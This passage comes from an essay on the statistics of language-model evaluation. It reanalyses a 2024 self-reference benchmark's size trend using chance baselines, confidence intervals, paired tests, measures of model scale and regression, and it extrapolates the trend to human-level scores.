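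If a model scores 54% from the endings alone, 54% is a better baseline for it than 50%. Because both scores come from the same items, the right comparison is item by item. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, the model gets 114 right with the full sentences and 108 with only the endings. It might be right only with the full sentence on 20 pairs and only with the ending on 14. McNemar's test uses just these 34 pairs. If you flipped a fair coin 34 times, the split would be at least as uneven as 20 to 14 about 39% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model uses the beginning of the sentence.

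Testing the endings alone can mislead in two ways. A model may show a bias when it sees only the endings but not when it sees the full sentence. A score of 50% from the endings also doesn't rule out a cue that depends on the beginning, such as a familiar phrase that one ending completes. New items in which the positive and negative endings are equally often true would test the negation cue better.

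### The best of several prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and report the highest score, which raises the score that luck alone can produce. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best score from t prompts with the best score from t independent random guessers.

If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right, the probability that all t guessers do so is F(k)^t. The expected best score follows from these probabilities. The best of ten guessers averages 57.5% on 100 two-choice items and about 55% on 200.

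The same method gives a p-value. The probability that the best of t guessers gets at least k items right is

1 − F(k − 1)^t

One guesser has a 2% chance of getting at least 115 of the 200 pairs (57.5%) right. The chance that the best of ten guessers scores that high is about 18%, so the same score would no longer be good evidence of ability.

Yauney and Mimno ran 288 experiments using six models and 16 tasks, and tried up to 200 prompts in each experiment. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 experiments. It beat the stronger baseline, the score that the best of an equal number of random guessers would get on average, in only 199. So 22% of the results that looked better than guessing did not beat the stronger baseline. The share would probably be smaller for stronger models, since these had 7 billion parameters and the researchers had compressed them to make the tasks harder.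 In published results on 15 other tasks, where researchers had tried ten prompts per model, the share was 3.3%.

The stronger baseline is calculated for independent guessers, but prompts given to one model usually produce related answers. Ten similar prompts offer fewer than ten independent chances to get lucky, so the baseline may be too strict. Yauney and Mimno leave tests that account for this dependence to future work. Another solution is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it once on another, which restores the 50% baseline. But with only 200 pairs, keeping 100 for the final score raises the standard error to 5 points, and the model would need to score about 60% to be distinguished from chance.

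The 2024 test used one prompt for each format, so its scores don't need this correction. But anyone who picks out the highest score in the table needs to apply it. Excluding GPT-4, the table has 35 scores from the generation and relative rules, and the highest is GPT-3.5 Turbo's 61%. The best of 35 independent guessers would score about 57.5% on average and reach 61% about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is therefore still some evidence against pure guessing, but much less than if it were the only score.

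### Choosing error bars for a small test

Miller recommends the bell-curve interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of items from the test, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to both methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval.

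The choice between the bell-curve and Wilson intervals hardly matters for scores near 50%. With 114 of 200 pairs correct, the bell-curve interval runs from 50.1% to 63.9% and the Wilson interval from 50.1% to 63.7%. The simulations covered accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the bell-curve interval does worst near 0 and 100%.

The 2024 table contains an example of this failure. Thrush and colleagues used a bootstrap and reported a score of 0.00 ± 0.00 for Mistral 0.1 base on written reasoning. Resampling 200 zeros can only produce zeros, but a model that scored zero on 200 pairs might still score above zero on the next one. If each pair is counted as a success or failure, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%.

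Opinions on the bootstrap differ partly because the tests differ in size. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, after finding in simulations that most versions were too narrow. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for graded scores and found that its false-positive rate was within a percentage point of the intended 5% at 500 items. The 2024 test, with 200 pairs, falls between these sizes. Its bootstrap margins for generation were 6.75 or 7 points, compared with 6.9 from the formula, so the bootstrap did not noticeably narrow them.

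There is more agreement that a comparison of two models on the same items should use the difference on each item, which cancels out the difficulty that the models share. Under the relative rule with examples, GPT-4 scored 66% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the five-point difference has a margin of error of 9.4 points. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would fall to 6.7 points, which is still too wide to show that the models differ.

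Kotawala reports that paired tests typically need less than half as many questions as Miller's "unpaired" formula. Pairing does reduce the number of questions needed, but "unpaired" is the wrong label, because Miller explicitly assumes a paired analysis in the sample-size formula and subtracts the covariance between the models.

The remaining disagreement is over which paired method to use. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian one. In Arawjo's simulations, an older method by Bonett and Price controlled false positives better and had better coverage in the worst cases, while the Bayesian method performed worse above about 125 items. Bonett and Price's interval is therefore the safer choice for 200 pairs scored right or wrong.

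More elaborate statistical models can estimate each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. Keller and colleagues use them to estimate generalized accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), however, advises relying on single best estimates from such models only when the data are dense. For sparse data, it recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods, which show more of the uncertainty.

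All the paired methods need a record of which items each model got right, and a table of averages does not contain one. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* collects such records for 270 benchmarks. With item-level results for the fourteen models in the 2024 test, a reader could measure the correlations assumed in the calculations above.

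## Deciding what counts as a larger model

Thrush and colleagues ordered their open-weight models by parameter count. Parameter count determines how much memory a model needs and, for most models, how much arithmetic it does per token. It also limits how much a model can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a 7B model could hold at most about 3.5 gigabytes of facts.

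The parameter count doesn't reflect how the developer trained the model, including which text they used, how much of it, and what training came afterwards. It also doesn't reflect how the tester runs the model. Thrush and colleagues ran the two 70B models at half precision, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, and all the other open-weight models at full precision. The effect is probably small, but every comparison with a 70B model in the 2024 test changes precision as well as size.

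### Training compute, data and later training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A common approximation, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) use in *Densing Law of LLMs*, is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

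Meta trained all the Llama 2 models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023) on 2 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025). For the smallest model, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. The later Llama 3 series used 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
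|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Parameter count and training compute both increase tenfold across the Llama 2 family. They rank its models in the same order, so scores from this family can't show which of the two matters. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B but 86% of its training compute. If Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 13B on a test, the higher score would belong to the model with fewer parameters but more training compute.

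Compute doesn't measure what is in the training data, and a small amount of the wrong data can have a huge effect. In experiments with models of up to 344 million parameters, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the training text. A single copy lowered the loss below what a fitted curve predicted for unlimited compute on clean data. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the figures may differ for larger ones.

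Models of the same size can also differ in their later training. Llama 2 70B averaged 56.6% as a base model and 54.05% as a chat model across the five probability-based measures in the 2024 test (averages calculated here from the published table). Starling, a 7B chat model from another developer, also averaged 54.05%. The gap between the two 70B models is slightly larger than the 2.4-point gap between the average 7B model and the average 70B model. Sampling error could account for much of the gap between the two 70B models, but a size trend this small could still easily come from an uneven mix of base and chat models.

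### Total and active parameters

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Each layer has eight blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks two of them. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) therefore distinguishes the total parameter count from the active count, which is the number of parameters used to process a single token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026).

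*Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the active count:

N(active) = N(attention) + N(feedforward)/s + N(unembedding)

The experts hold the feedforward parameters, and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, here 8/2 = 4. The other two terms cover parts of the network that every token passes through. Solving for Mixtral's totals gives about 45 billion parameters in the experts and a little under 2 billion in the shared parts. One expert from each layer plus the shared parts comes to about 7 billion, which explains the "8x7B" label. The total is 47 billion rather than 56 billion because the shared parts count only once.

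Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so N in the 6ND formula should be 13 billion for Mixtral. Mixtral is about the same size as Llama 2 13B by active parameters but falls between the 13B and 70B models by total parameters, so the choice of measure affects the 2024 trend.

Whether total or active parameters are the better measure of size probably depends on the ability being tested. In Bojie Li's data on mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall of obscure facts, and active parameters explained 41%. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reanalysed an earlier version of the study and consider the gap partly an artefact, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range. Active parameters did only about 13% worse when measured by the typical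 error in predicting a model's size. Sturgeon and Chan still agree that total parameters predict factual knowledge better.

Reasoning seems to follow a different rule. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models under fixed compute budgets while varying total and active parameters. Memorisation improved with more total parameters. On reasoning tasks, models with the same training loss did better if they used more active compute. Adding total parameters helped reasoning only while there was enough training data per parameter. Counting the words in a sentence looks more like reasoning than like recalling an obscure fact, so the active parameter count may be the better measure of model size for the 2024 test. Nobody appears to have checked this for self-referential sentences.

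### Compute spent while answering

A model can also use more compute after training by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Processing or writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning with a 7B model therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing 100 with a 70B model.

Running the same model with different reasoning budgets measures the effect of reasoning with size and training held constant. *ReasonLab* (2026) did this on multiple-choice questions. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families.

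The small second gain doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless, because the models averaged only 590 to 1,611 tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the higher limit. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) controlled the length more directly, by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped early and cutting off its reasoning at the limit. Past about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened earlier on easy problems.

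The benefit of more thinking also depends on the task. *GIM* (2026) treats each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker. Moving from low to medium thinking raised the average score by 0.37 units on the paper's ability scale for quantitative reasoning, and by 0.17 for tasks about constraints.

The probability-based measures in the 2024 test avoid this problem because the models write no reasoning. The written-reasoning measure still has it, as would a new test of current models that left each one on its default setting. If larger models also reasoned for longer by default, some of the apparent effect of size would come from the extra reasoning. Testers should record the number of tokens each model used as well as the token limit.

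### Scores at a fixed size have risen

A 7B model from 2026 can be much better than one from 2023. Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the rate of improvement with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a standard reference series would need to match its score. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a 4B model with a density of 3 performs like a 12B reference model.

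To estimate effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss on the test answers from model size and training tokens. These models scored little above chance, so the researchers used stronger models to fit a second curve that predicts test score from loss. To find a model's effective size, they use the second curve to convert its score to a loss, then the first to convert that loss to a size, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

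They applied this method to 29 open base models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a pattern they named the "densing law". The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

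At that rate, density rises almost elevenfold in a year. If the law held for self-reference, the best 7B model of one year would do about as well as the best 70B model of the year before. A one-year gap in release dates could then hide the effect of the whole range of sizes in the 2024 test, or be mistaken for it.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate. Xiao and colleagues fitted their loss curve to models of up to 0.8 billion parameters, so every effective size above that is an extrapolation. Sturgeon and Chan object that the work relies on tiny in-house models and doesn't control for obvious confounds, and they ask whether the law simply reflects developers using more compute to train small models. Xiao and colleagues credit much of the rise to more and better training data. Because the reference model is trained on only 1 trillion tokens, a model like Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion,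 gains density even if nothing else about its training has improved. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, which would inflate the results.

The improvement also varies by ability. Bojie Li fitted accuracy on obscure facts to model size and release date for 100 open-weight models. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which was not significantly different from zero, while his version of the densing law predicted about 15 points. Sturgeon and Chan found that 131 of the test's 1,400 questions were ambiguous or incorrect, but none of their checks revealed a clear time trend. But they reject his claim to have falsified the densing law, because it was never meant to cover this kind of recall.

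*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models would exceed. For 13B models, this score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro.

When Zhang and colleagues fixed training compute instead of model size, the top score on MMLU-Pro hardly changed from one period to the next, but the top mathematics score kept rising. One explanation is that small models got better at MMLU-Pro mainly because developers trained them for longer, while progress in mathematics also came from better methods. The two analyses use different statistical models, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

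None of these studies tested models on self-referential sentences. The 2024 items depend more on counting and grammar than on rare facts, so models of a given size probably score higher on them now, but by an unknown amount.

### Alternatives to parameter count

Training compute is the natural measure of scale when the question is how much performance a given amount of training can produce. It accounts for the number of training tokens, which parameter count ignores, but not for differences between developers in data quality, methods and later training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less. The relation between compute and score was much more regular for the best scores that models reached after further training. Those best scores show what is achievable with a given amount of compute, and a typical model may score well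 below them.

Training loss is a closer measure of what a model has learned. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On most tasks, their scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on different curves when plotted against compute. The Pythia models, which differ in size and have public checkpoints from throughout training, showed the same pattern. But loss is comparable only between models measured on the same text in the same way. Even then, equal loss may not mean equal ability, since Nakamura and colleagues found different reasoning scores at equal loss.

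Comparing models by release date measures how fast the field is improving, rather than the effect of scale. Release dates are public for nearly every model, including closed ones of undisclosed size, but almost everything else about the models changes over time too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency roughly two- to sixfold. These two causes of improvement are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch from an older kind of network to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data.

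General-capability scores rank models by their results on other tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) summarised the abilities of about 100 public models with a few underlying scores. In this account, model families follow the same law but differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. With such scores, a researcher can fit one trend to models from several developers without assuming that their 7B models are equally capable.

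The research group Epoch AI scores models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. The points have no meaning outside the index, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as a drawback of combining many benchmarks.

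These scores can show whether self-reference improves along with general ability or lags behind it, but not that size caused the improvement, because better data, later training, longer reasoning and leaked test questions can also raise a general score. A single general score also may not track every skill. Zhang and colleagues reduced results on several benchmarks to three components that explained about 95% of the variation, and only one of them rose clearly with training compute.

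### What to hold fixed

To support the claim that size itself improves scores, a tester should compare models that share the same training text, tokenizer, basic design and later training. The tester should also use the same prompt, scoring rule, numerical precision and amount of reasoning for every model.

Ordinary models of different sizes can't have both the same number of training tokens and the same training compute. If a 7B and a 70B model both train on 2 trillion tokens, the larger one uses ten times the compute. If both use 8.4 × 10²² operations, the larger one trains on only 200 billion tokens. Comparing models at equal tokens tests whether a larger model learns more from the same text, while comparing them at equal compute tests whether it performs better for the same amount of computation. A larger model could learn more from each token and still do no better at equal compute,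 because it trains on fewer tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a cleaner test of the effect of total parameter count. In one set of runs, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) raised the total from 82 million to 765 million while keeping active parameters at about 82 million and training data at 1.6 billion tokens. Training compute stayed nearly constant, so neither compute nor data could explain differences in the results. The same design with larger models could test whether total parameter count affects performance on self-reference tasks.

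In the 2024 test, the three Llama 2 base models come closest to a controlled comparison. They share a developer and a token count, although the largest ran at half precision. If scores rose reliably with size across these three, that would be evidence that larger models do better when trained on the same number of tokens, partly because their training uses more compute. Adding the Mistral, Mixtral and Starling models gives more scores to compare, but then the data and later training also vary along with size.

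## Testing whether scores rise with size

The "clear scaling trend" that Thrush and colleagues report is a line through four points. Each point is the average score of the open-weight models of one size on the five probability-based measures. The published results include every score needed to rebuild the graph.

| Measure | 7B (5 models) | 13B (2) | Mixtral 8x7B (2) | 70B (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
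| Generation | 53.40% | 55.50% | 53.50% | 54.75% |
| True/false, no examples | 52.30% | 52.00% | 55.38% | 53.75% |
| True/false, with examples | 50.60% | 52.63% | 52.63% | 52.63% |
| Relative, no examples | 53.60% | 51.50% | 55.75% | 58.00% |
| Relative, with examples | 54.80% | 54.75% | 56.25% | 57.50% |
| Average | 52.94% | 53.28% | 54.70% | 55.33% |

The average score rises with each increase in model size, by 2.4 points in total, but none of the five measures rises at every step. The 70B models still score higher than the 7B models on all five, so the overall rise doesn't come from a single measure. The relative rule without examples rises most, by 4.4 points.

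The rise is only about as large as the differences between models of the same size. The five 7B models range from 52.0% to 54.05%, a spread of about two points.

### One ordering in 24

Thrush and colleagues had only two to five models at each size and did not think a confidence interval for each point would be informative, so they used a simpler test. If size had no effect, the four average scores would be equally likely to come in any order. Only one of the 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) rises at every step, so p = 1/24, or about 0.042.

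This test is one-sided because it counts only rises as evidence. A steady fall would have been just as unlikely by chance, and counting both gives p = 2/24, or 0.083. A one-sided test is reasonable when a fall is implausible. Here a fall was plausible, even though larger models usually do better, because every item in the task has a tempting wrong answer, and Hu and Frank found that larger models strongly preferred such answers on trick questions. The two-sided value is therefore safer.

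The test also reaches significance only if the averages rise at every step. Swapping two neighbouring averages would leave the trend almost intact but raise p to 4/24, or 0.167, because p would then count the steady rise and the three orders that are one such swap away from it. The 7B and 13B averages are only 0.34 points apart. The 13B average is based on 2,000 scores (2 models × 5 measures × 200 pairs), and seven more failures would have put it below the 7B average. Removing any one of Llama 2 13B base, Llama 2 70B base or Mixtral chat also breaks the order.

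If models are grouped by active parameters, Mixtral belongs with the 13B models, which leaves three groups with averages of 52.9%, 54.0% and 55.3%. The averages still rise with size, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so p is 1/6. That is the smallest p-value this method can give for three averages, so even a steep trend would not be significant.

With the written-reasoning scores included, the averages are 47.6%, 45.6%, 49.5% and 48.3%, and no longer rise steadily with model size. Thrush and colleagues had good reason to leave those scores out, but the trend depends on that decision.

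### Base models rise and chat models do not

The best evidence for the trend is in the individual scores, which the four averages do not show. The three Llama 2 base models come from the same developer and were trained on the same number of tokens. From smallest to largest, they averaged 52.0%, 54.25% and 56.6%. Four of the five measures rise with each increase in size.

Mistral's base models fit the same pattern. Mistral 0.1 averaged 53.15% and Mixtral 55.55%, so all five base models in the test rank in order of total size, with both 7B models at the bottom. Because two of the sizes are the same, there are 60 ways to assign the five sizes to the five scores, and only one puts every larger model above every smaller one.

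| Scores compared | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Four size averages, as published | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Three size averages, Mixtral counted as 13B | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Three Llama 2 base models | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Five base models | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Five base models, Mixtral counted as 13B | 0.033 | 0.067 |

Only the first one-sided value comes from the paper. The values for the five base models are better evidence than the published test, and they don't require averaging base and chat models.

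The chat models' scores, by contrast, did not rise consistently with size. The Llama 2 chat models averaged 52.55%, 52.3% and 54.05%. Across the twelve possible pairs of chat models of different sizes, the larger model scored higher in seven, lower in four and the same in one, which is little better than a random order would give. The tie is between Llama 2 70B chat and Starling, which has a tenth of the parameters.

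Chat training may have hidden a real improvement, for example by making models favor "True" or "False" regardless of the statement. Or the order of the base models may be partly luck. Anyone who splits eleven models into groups after seeing their scores has a fair chance of finding one group with a tidy trend, so 0.017 overstates the evidence.

These p-values also don't account for the choice of items, because their calculation treats the labels on the models as random but the 200 pairs as fixed. The same models could have ranked in a different order on a different 200 pairs.

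### How many items a small gap needs

The difference between the 7B and 70B averages is 2.4 points. Suppose two models really have accuracies of 53% and 55.4% on a measure that marks each item right or wrong. If their results are unrelated, the number of items each must answer for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, in a two-sided 5% test, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

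The top of the fraction is about 7.84 × 0.496 and the bottom is 0.024², so n is about 6,800. With 200 items, the chance of detecting the gap is about 8%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. A gap would have to be about 14 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it with 200 items.

Small score gaps are hard to detect even on much larger tests. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, sampling noise can often explain a two-point gap on a few thousand items. In a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

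Pairing the two models' results item by item reduces the number of items needed from 6,800 to about 6,800 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between models. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. It would have been twice as large if the results were unrelated, so r was about 0.5. At that correlation, about 3,400 items would be enough.

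The saving may be smaller near chance. Two models that are guessing independently have an r of zero, so pairing them gains nothing.

Wang found that asking each question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller differences detectable, because a model's written answers to the same question often vary. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging wouldn't help with the probability-based measures in the 2024 test, because a model assigns the same probabilities every time, but it would help in a new test that used written reasoning.

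These item counts are for two models and one measure. The 2024 averages combine five measures and several models, so they are less noisy than a single score. But the measures all use the same 200 pairs, and the true/false and relative rules also use the same probabilities, so the five measures provide much less information than five separate tests would. Calculating how much less would require item-level results.

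Writing 3,400 items like these by hand would take a lot of work. A program could generate thousands of sentences that state their own word count, but they would be so alike that each would add little information. The test would also cover only a small part of self-reference.

Testing a wider range of model sizes can reduce the number of items needed to detect a trend. If scores rose steadily by 2.4 points for every tenfold increase in size, a model 170 times larger than another would score 5.4 points higher. Detecting that gap would take about 1,400 items without pairing, or 700 with pairing and an r of 0.5. A steady rise is doubtful, however, because the smallest models may all be guessing.

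### Choosing a family of models

A good test of the trend would use many sizes from one model family. The scores of five sizes can fall in 120 possible orders and those of eight in 40,320, so even the simple test of whether scores rise at every step in size becomes much stronger with more sizes.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a set of models for this kind of research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same public data in the same order. The researchers also trained a second set on the data with near-duplicates removed, and released 154 saved versions of every model from different points in its training. A tester can therefore compare sizes at equal amounts of training and check whether a trend also appears earlier in training.

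Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. This matters most for the smallest models. The 70M model has only 19 million non-embedding parameters, so the largest model is about 170 times its size by total parameters but 600 times by the recommended count.

Pythia's main weakness is that its models may be too poor at the task. When Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical, no Pythia model, even the one with 12 billion parameters, did appreciably better than chance. Both sizes of OLMo, another fully open family, also stayed near chance. A flat line at 50% would show only that the tested models were too small or poorly trained to do the task. Scores might still rise with size in better models.

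Newer families are stronger but have fewer sizes or less public data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes fully open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on "up to 6T tokens", so a tester would first need to check whether all three were trained on the same amount. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes their successors, which come in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion.

Alibaba's Qwen3 may be the best compromise. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of factual recall, used Qwen3 base models at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and further-trained versions at those sizes and at 32 billion. All were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens. A tester could give both versions at each shared size the same self-referential items to see whether further training flattens the trend, as the 2024 scores suggest it might.

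Comparing models from one family doesn't remove luck in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each copy started from different random parameters and saw the data in different batches. Average accuracy was mostly consistent, and only two of the 50 runs, including the originals, were unusual, both at the largest size. But copies of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

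A two-point gap between one model of each size could therefore come from the particular training runs. Error bars based on test items don't account for this variation. Wang found that models differing only in random seed produced more "significant" differences than item sampling would explain on one question-answering test, but fewer on another.

The smallest models can also get worse late in training, so comparing only the final versions could exaggerate the benefit of size. On the tasks that van der Wal and colleagues tracked, accuracy fell between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. On the hardest tasks, all five sizes performed no better than guessing.

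### Analysing individual answers

Averaging the scores at each model size discards most of the data. A regression on individual answers keeps it and can separate the effect of size from item difficulty and differences between model families.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, provide a good example from a different subject. They had exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation, and wanted to know whether larger models are better at answering in the original language or simply better at everything. They used questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those about mathematics and physics. They left out closed models, whose sizes are not public, and used 22 open-weight models from six families. In simplified form, their regression was

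logit(π) = β₀ + β₁ log N + β₂c + β₃(c × log N) + item effect + language effect + family effects

π is the probability of a correct answer and N is the number of parameters. The logit is log(π/(1 − π)), which is zero when π is 50%. The variable c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. β₁ measures how much English answers improve with size, β₂ is the difference between the languages at average size, and β₃ measures how much more the original language gains from size than English does.

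The item effect allows for some questions being harder than others. The family effects give each model family its own starting level and slope. Without these terms, the regression would treat thousands of related answers as independent evidence about size, and its intervals would be too narrow.

The estimate of β₁ was 0.430, with a 95% interval from 0.138 to 0.727, so larger models did better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If a model answered half the questions correctly, we would then expect one ten times its size to answer 73% correctly. The estimate of β₃ was 0.079, with an interval from −0.214 to 0.447.

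Romanou and colleagues conclude that they have no reliable evidence that larger models narrow the language gap. However, the data do not rule out substantial narrowing, because the upper end of the interval is slightly larger than the estimated effect of size itself.

The intervals are wide even though the benchmark has more than 220,000 questions, because there were only six families and their slopes differed greatly. The slope was 0.08 for the two Apertus models and 0.57 for the six Gemma models. Adding families would have done more to narrow the intervals than adding questions.

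The intervals may still be too narrow. The regression has no separate effect for each model, so it can't account for a model that is unusually good or bad for its size and family. It also lets the effect of size vary between families, but not the language gap or how that gap changes with size. Hu and Frank let all three vary in their regressions on size and question format, which is safer when the main question is about β₃.

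### Adding a control and deciding in advance

The same regression would work for self-reference, with c equal to 1 for a self-referential item and 0 for its control, in which one sentence describes another. It would omit the language effect and should include a separate effect for each model. The slope for self-referential items would be β₁ + β₃, and a positive value would support the claim that scores rise with size. A positive β₃ would support the stronger claim that self-reference improves more with size than counting, spelling and grammar do.

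The 2024 results give a rough idea of β₃. On the 95 pairs with a control, the control score minus the original score averaged −0.5 points at 7B, −0.9 at 13B, +1.5 for Mixtral and +1.0 at 70B. So from the smallest models to the largest, the controls gained about 1.5 points more than the self-referential items. Most of the individual differences behind these averages have margins of 2 to 12 points, so this 1.5-point gap could easily be noise. But the results show no sign that size helped with self-reference in particular.

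The tester should also choose the measures and the analysis before seeing any scores. A tester could analyse the 2024 table with or without written reasoning, by total or active parameters, with base models, chat models or both, and with a one-sided or two-sided test. These choices allow 24 analyses, and the few in the table above give p-values from 0.017 to 0.333.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further safeguards from earlier work on changes in model output, including a null test and a positive control. The null test compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The positive control is a case with a known effect that the method should detect. For a size trend, the null test could compare two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, and the positive control could be a task on which larger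 models are known to do better.

The earlier work also set in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. For example, a tester might decide that a rise of less than one point per tenfold increase in size is too small to matter. The test could then support a claim of no useful trend only if the whole interval for the slope lay between −1 and +1.

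## Predicting larger models from scores near chance

Thrush and colleagues ask whether their trend will continue but do not estimate how large a model would have to be to match people. The forecasts below use the published scores and are not in the paper. People averaged about 91% on the two measures with a human baseline, and the open-weight models averaged 52.9% at 7B and 55.3% at 70B. The forecasts assume that this rise with size is real, which is uncertain from the 2024 data.

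### Extending the trend to the human level

Suppose scores gain the same number of points with every tenfold increase in model size. They rise 2.4 points from 7B to 70B, so closing the remaining gap of 35.7 points would take about 15 further tenfold increases, to 7 × 10²⁵ parameters.

A straight line is the wrong shape for a score, because it eventually passes 100%. An S-shaped curve is more realistic. It leaves the chance level slowly, rises fastest halfway up and flattens near the top:

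score = 50 + 50/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b log₁₀ N

N is the number of parameters, and the data determine a and b. The two averages give z = −2.788 at 7B and −2.132 at 70B, so z rises by 0.656 with each tenfold increase in N. A score of 91% requires z = 1.516, which is 3.648 higher than at 70B. That takes about 5.6 more tenfold increases, to roughly 28 quadrillion parameters.

With only 200 pairs, each average could easily be off by nearly two points. If the true values were 51% and 57%, the same kind of curve would reach 91% after only 1.6 tenfold increases, at about 3 trillion parameters. Errors of the same size in the other direction would make the true values 54.8% and 53.6%. Scores would then fall with size, and no model would ever reach the human level. (All the models answered the same items, so their errors probably cancel in part, which makes both cases less likely than they would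 otherwise be.)

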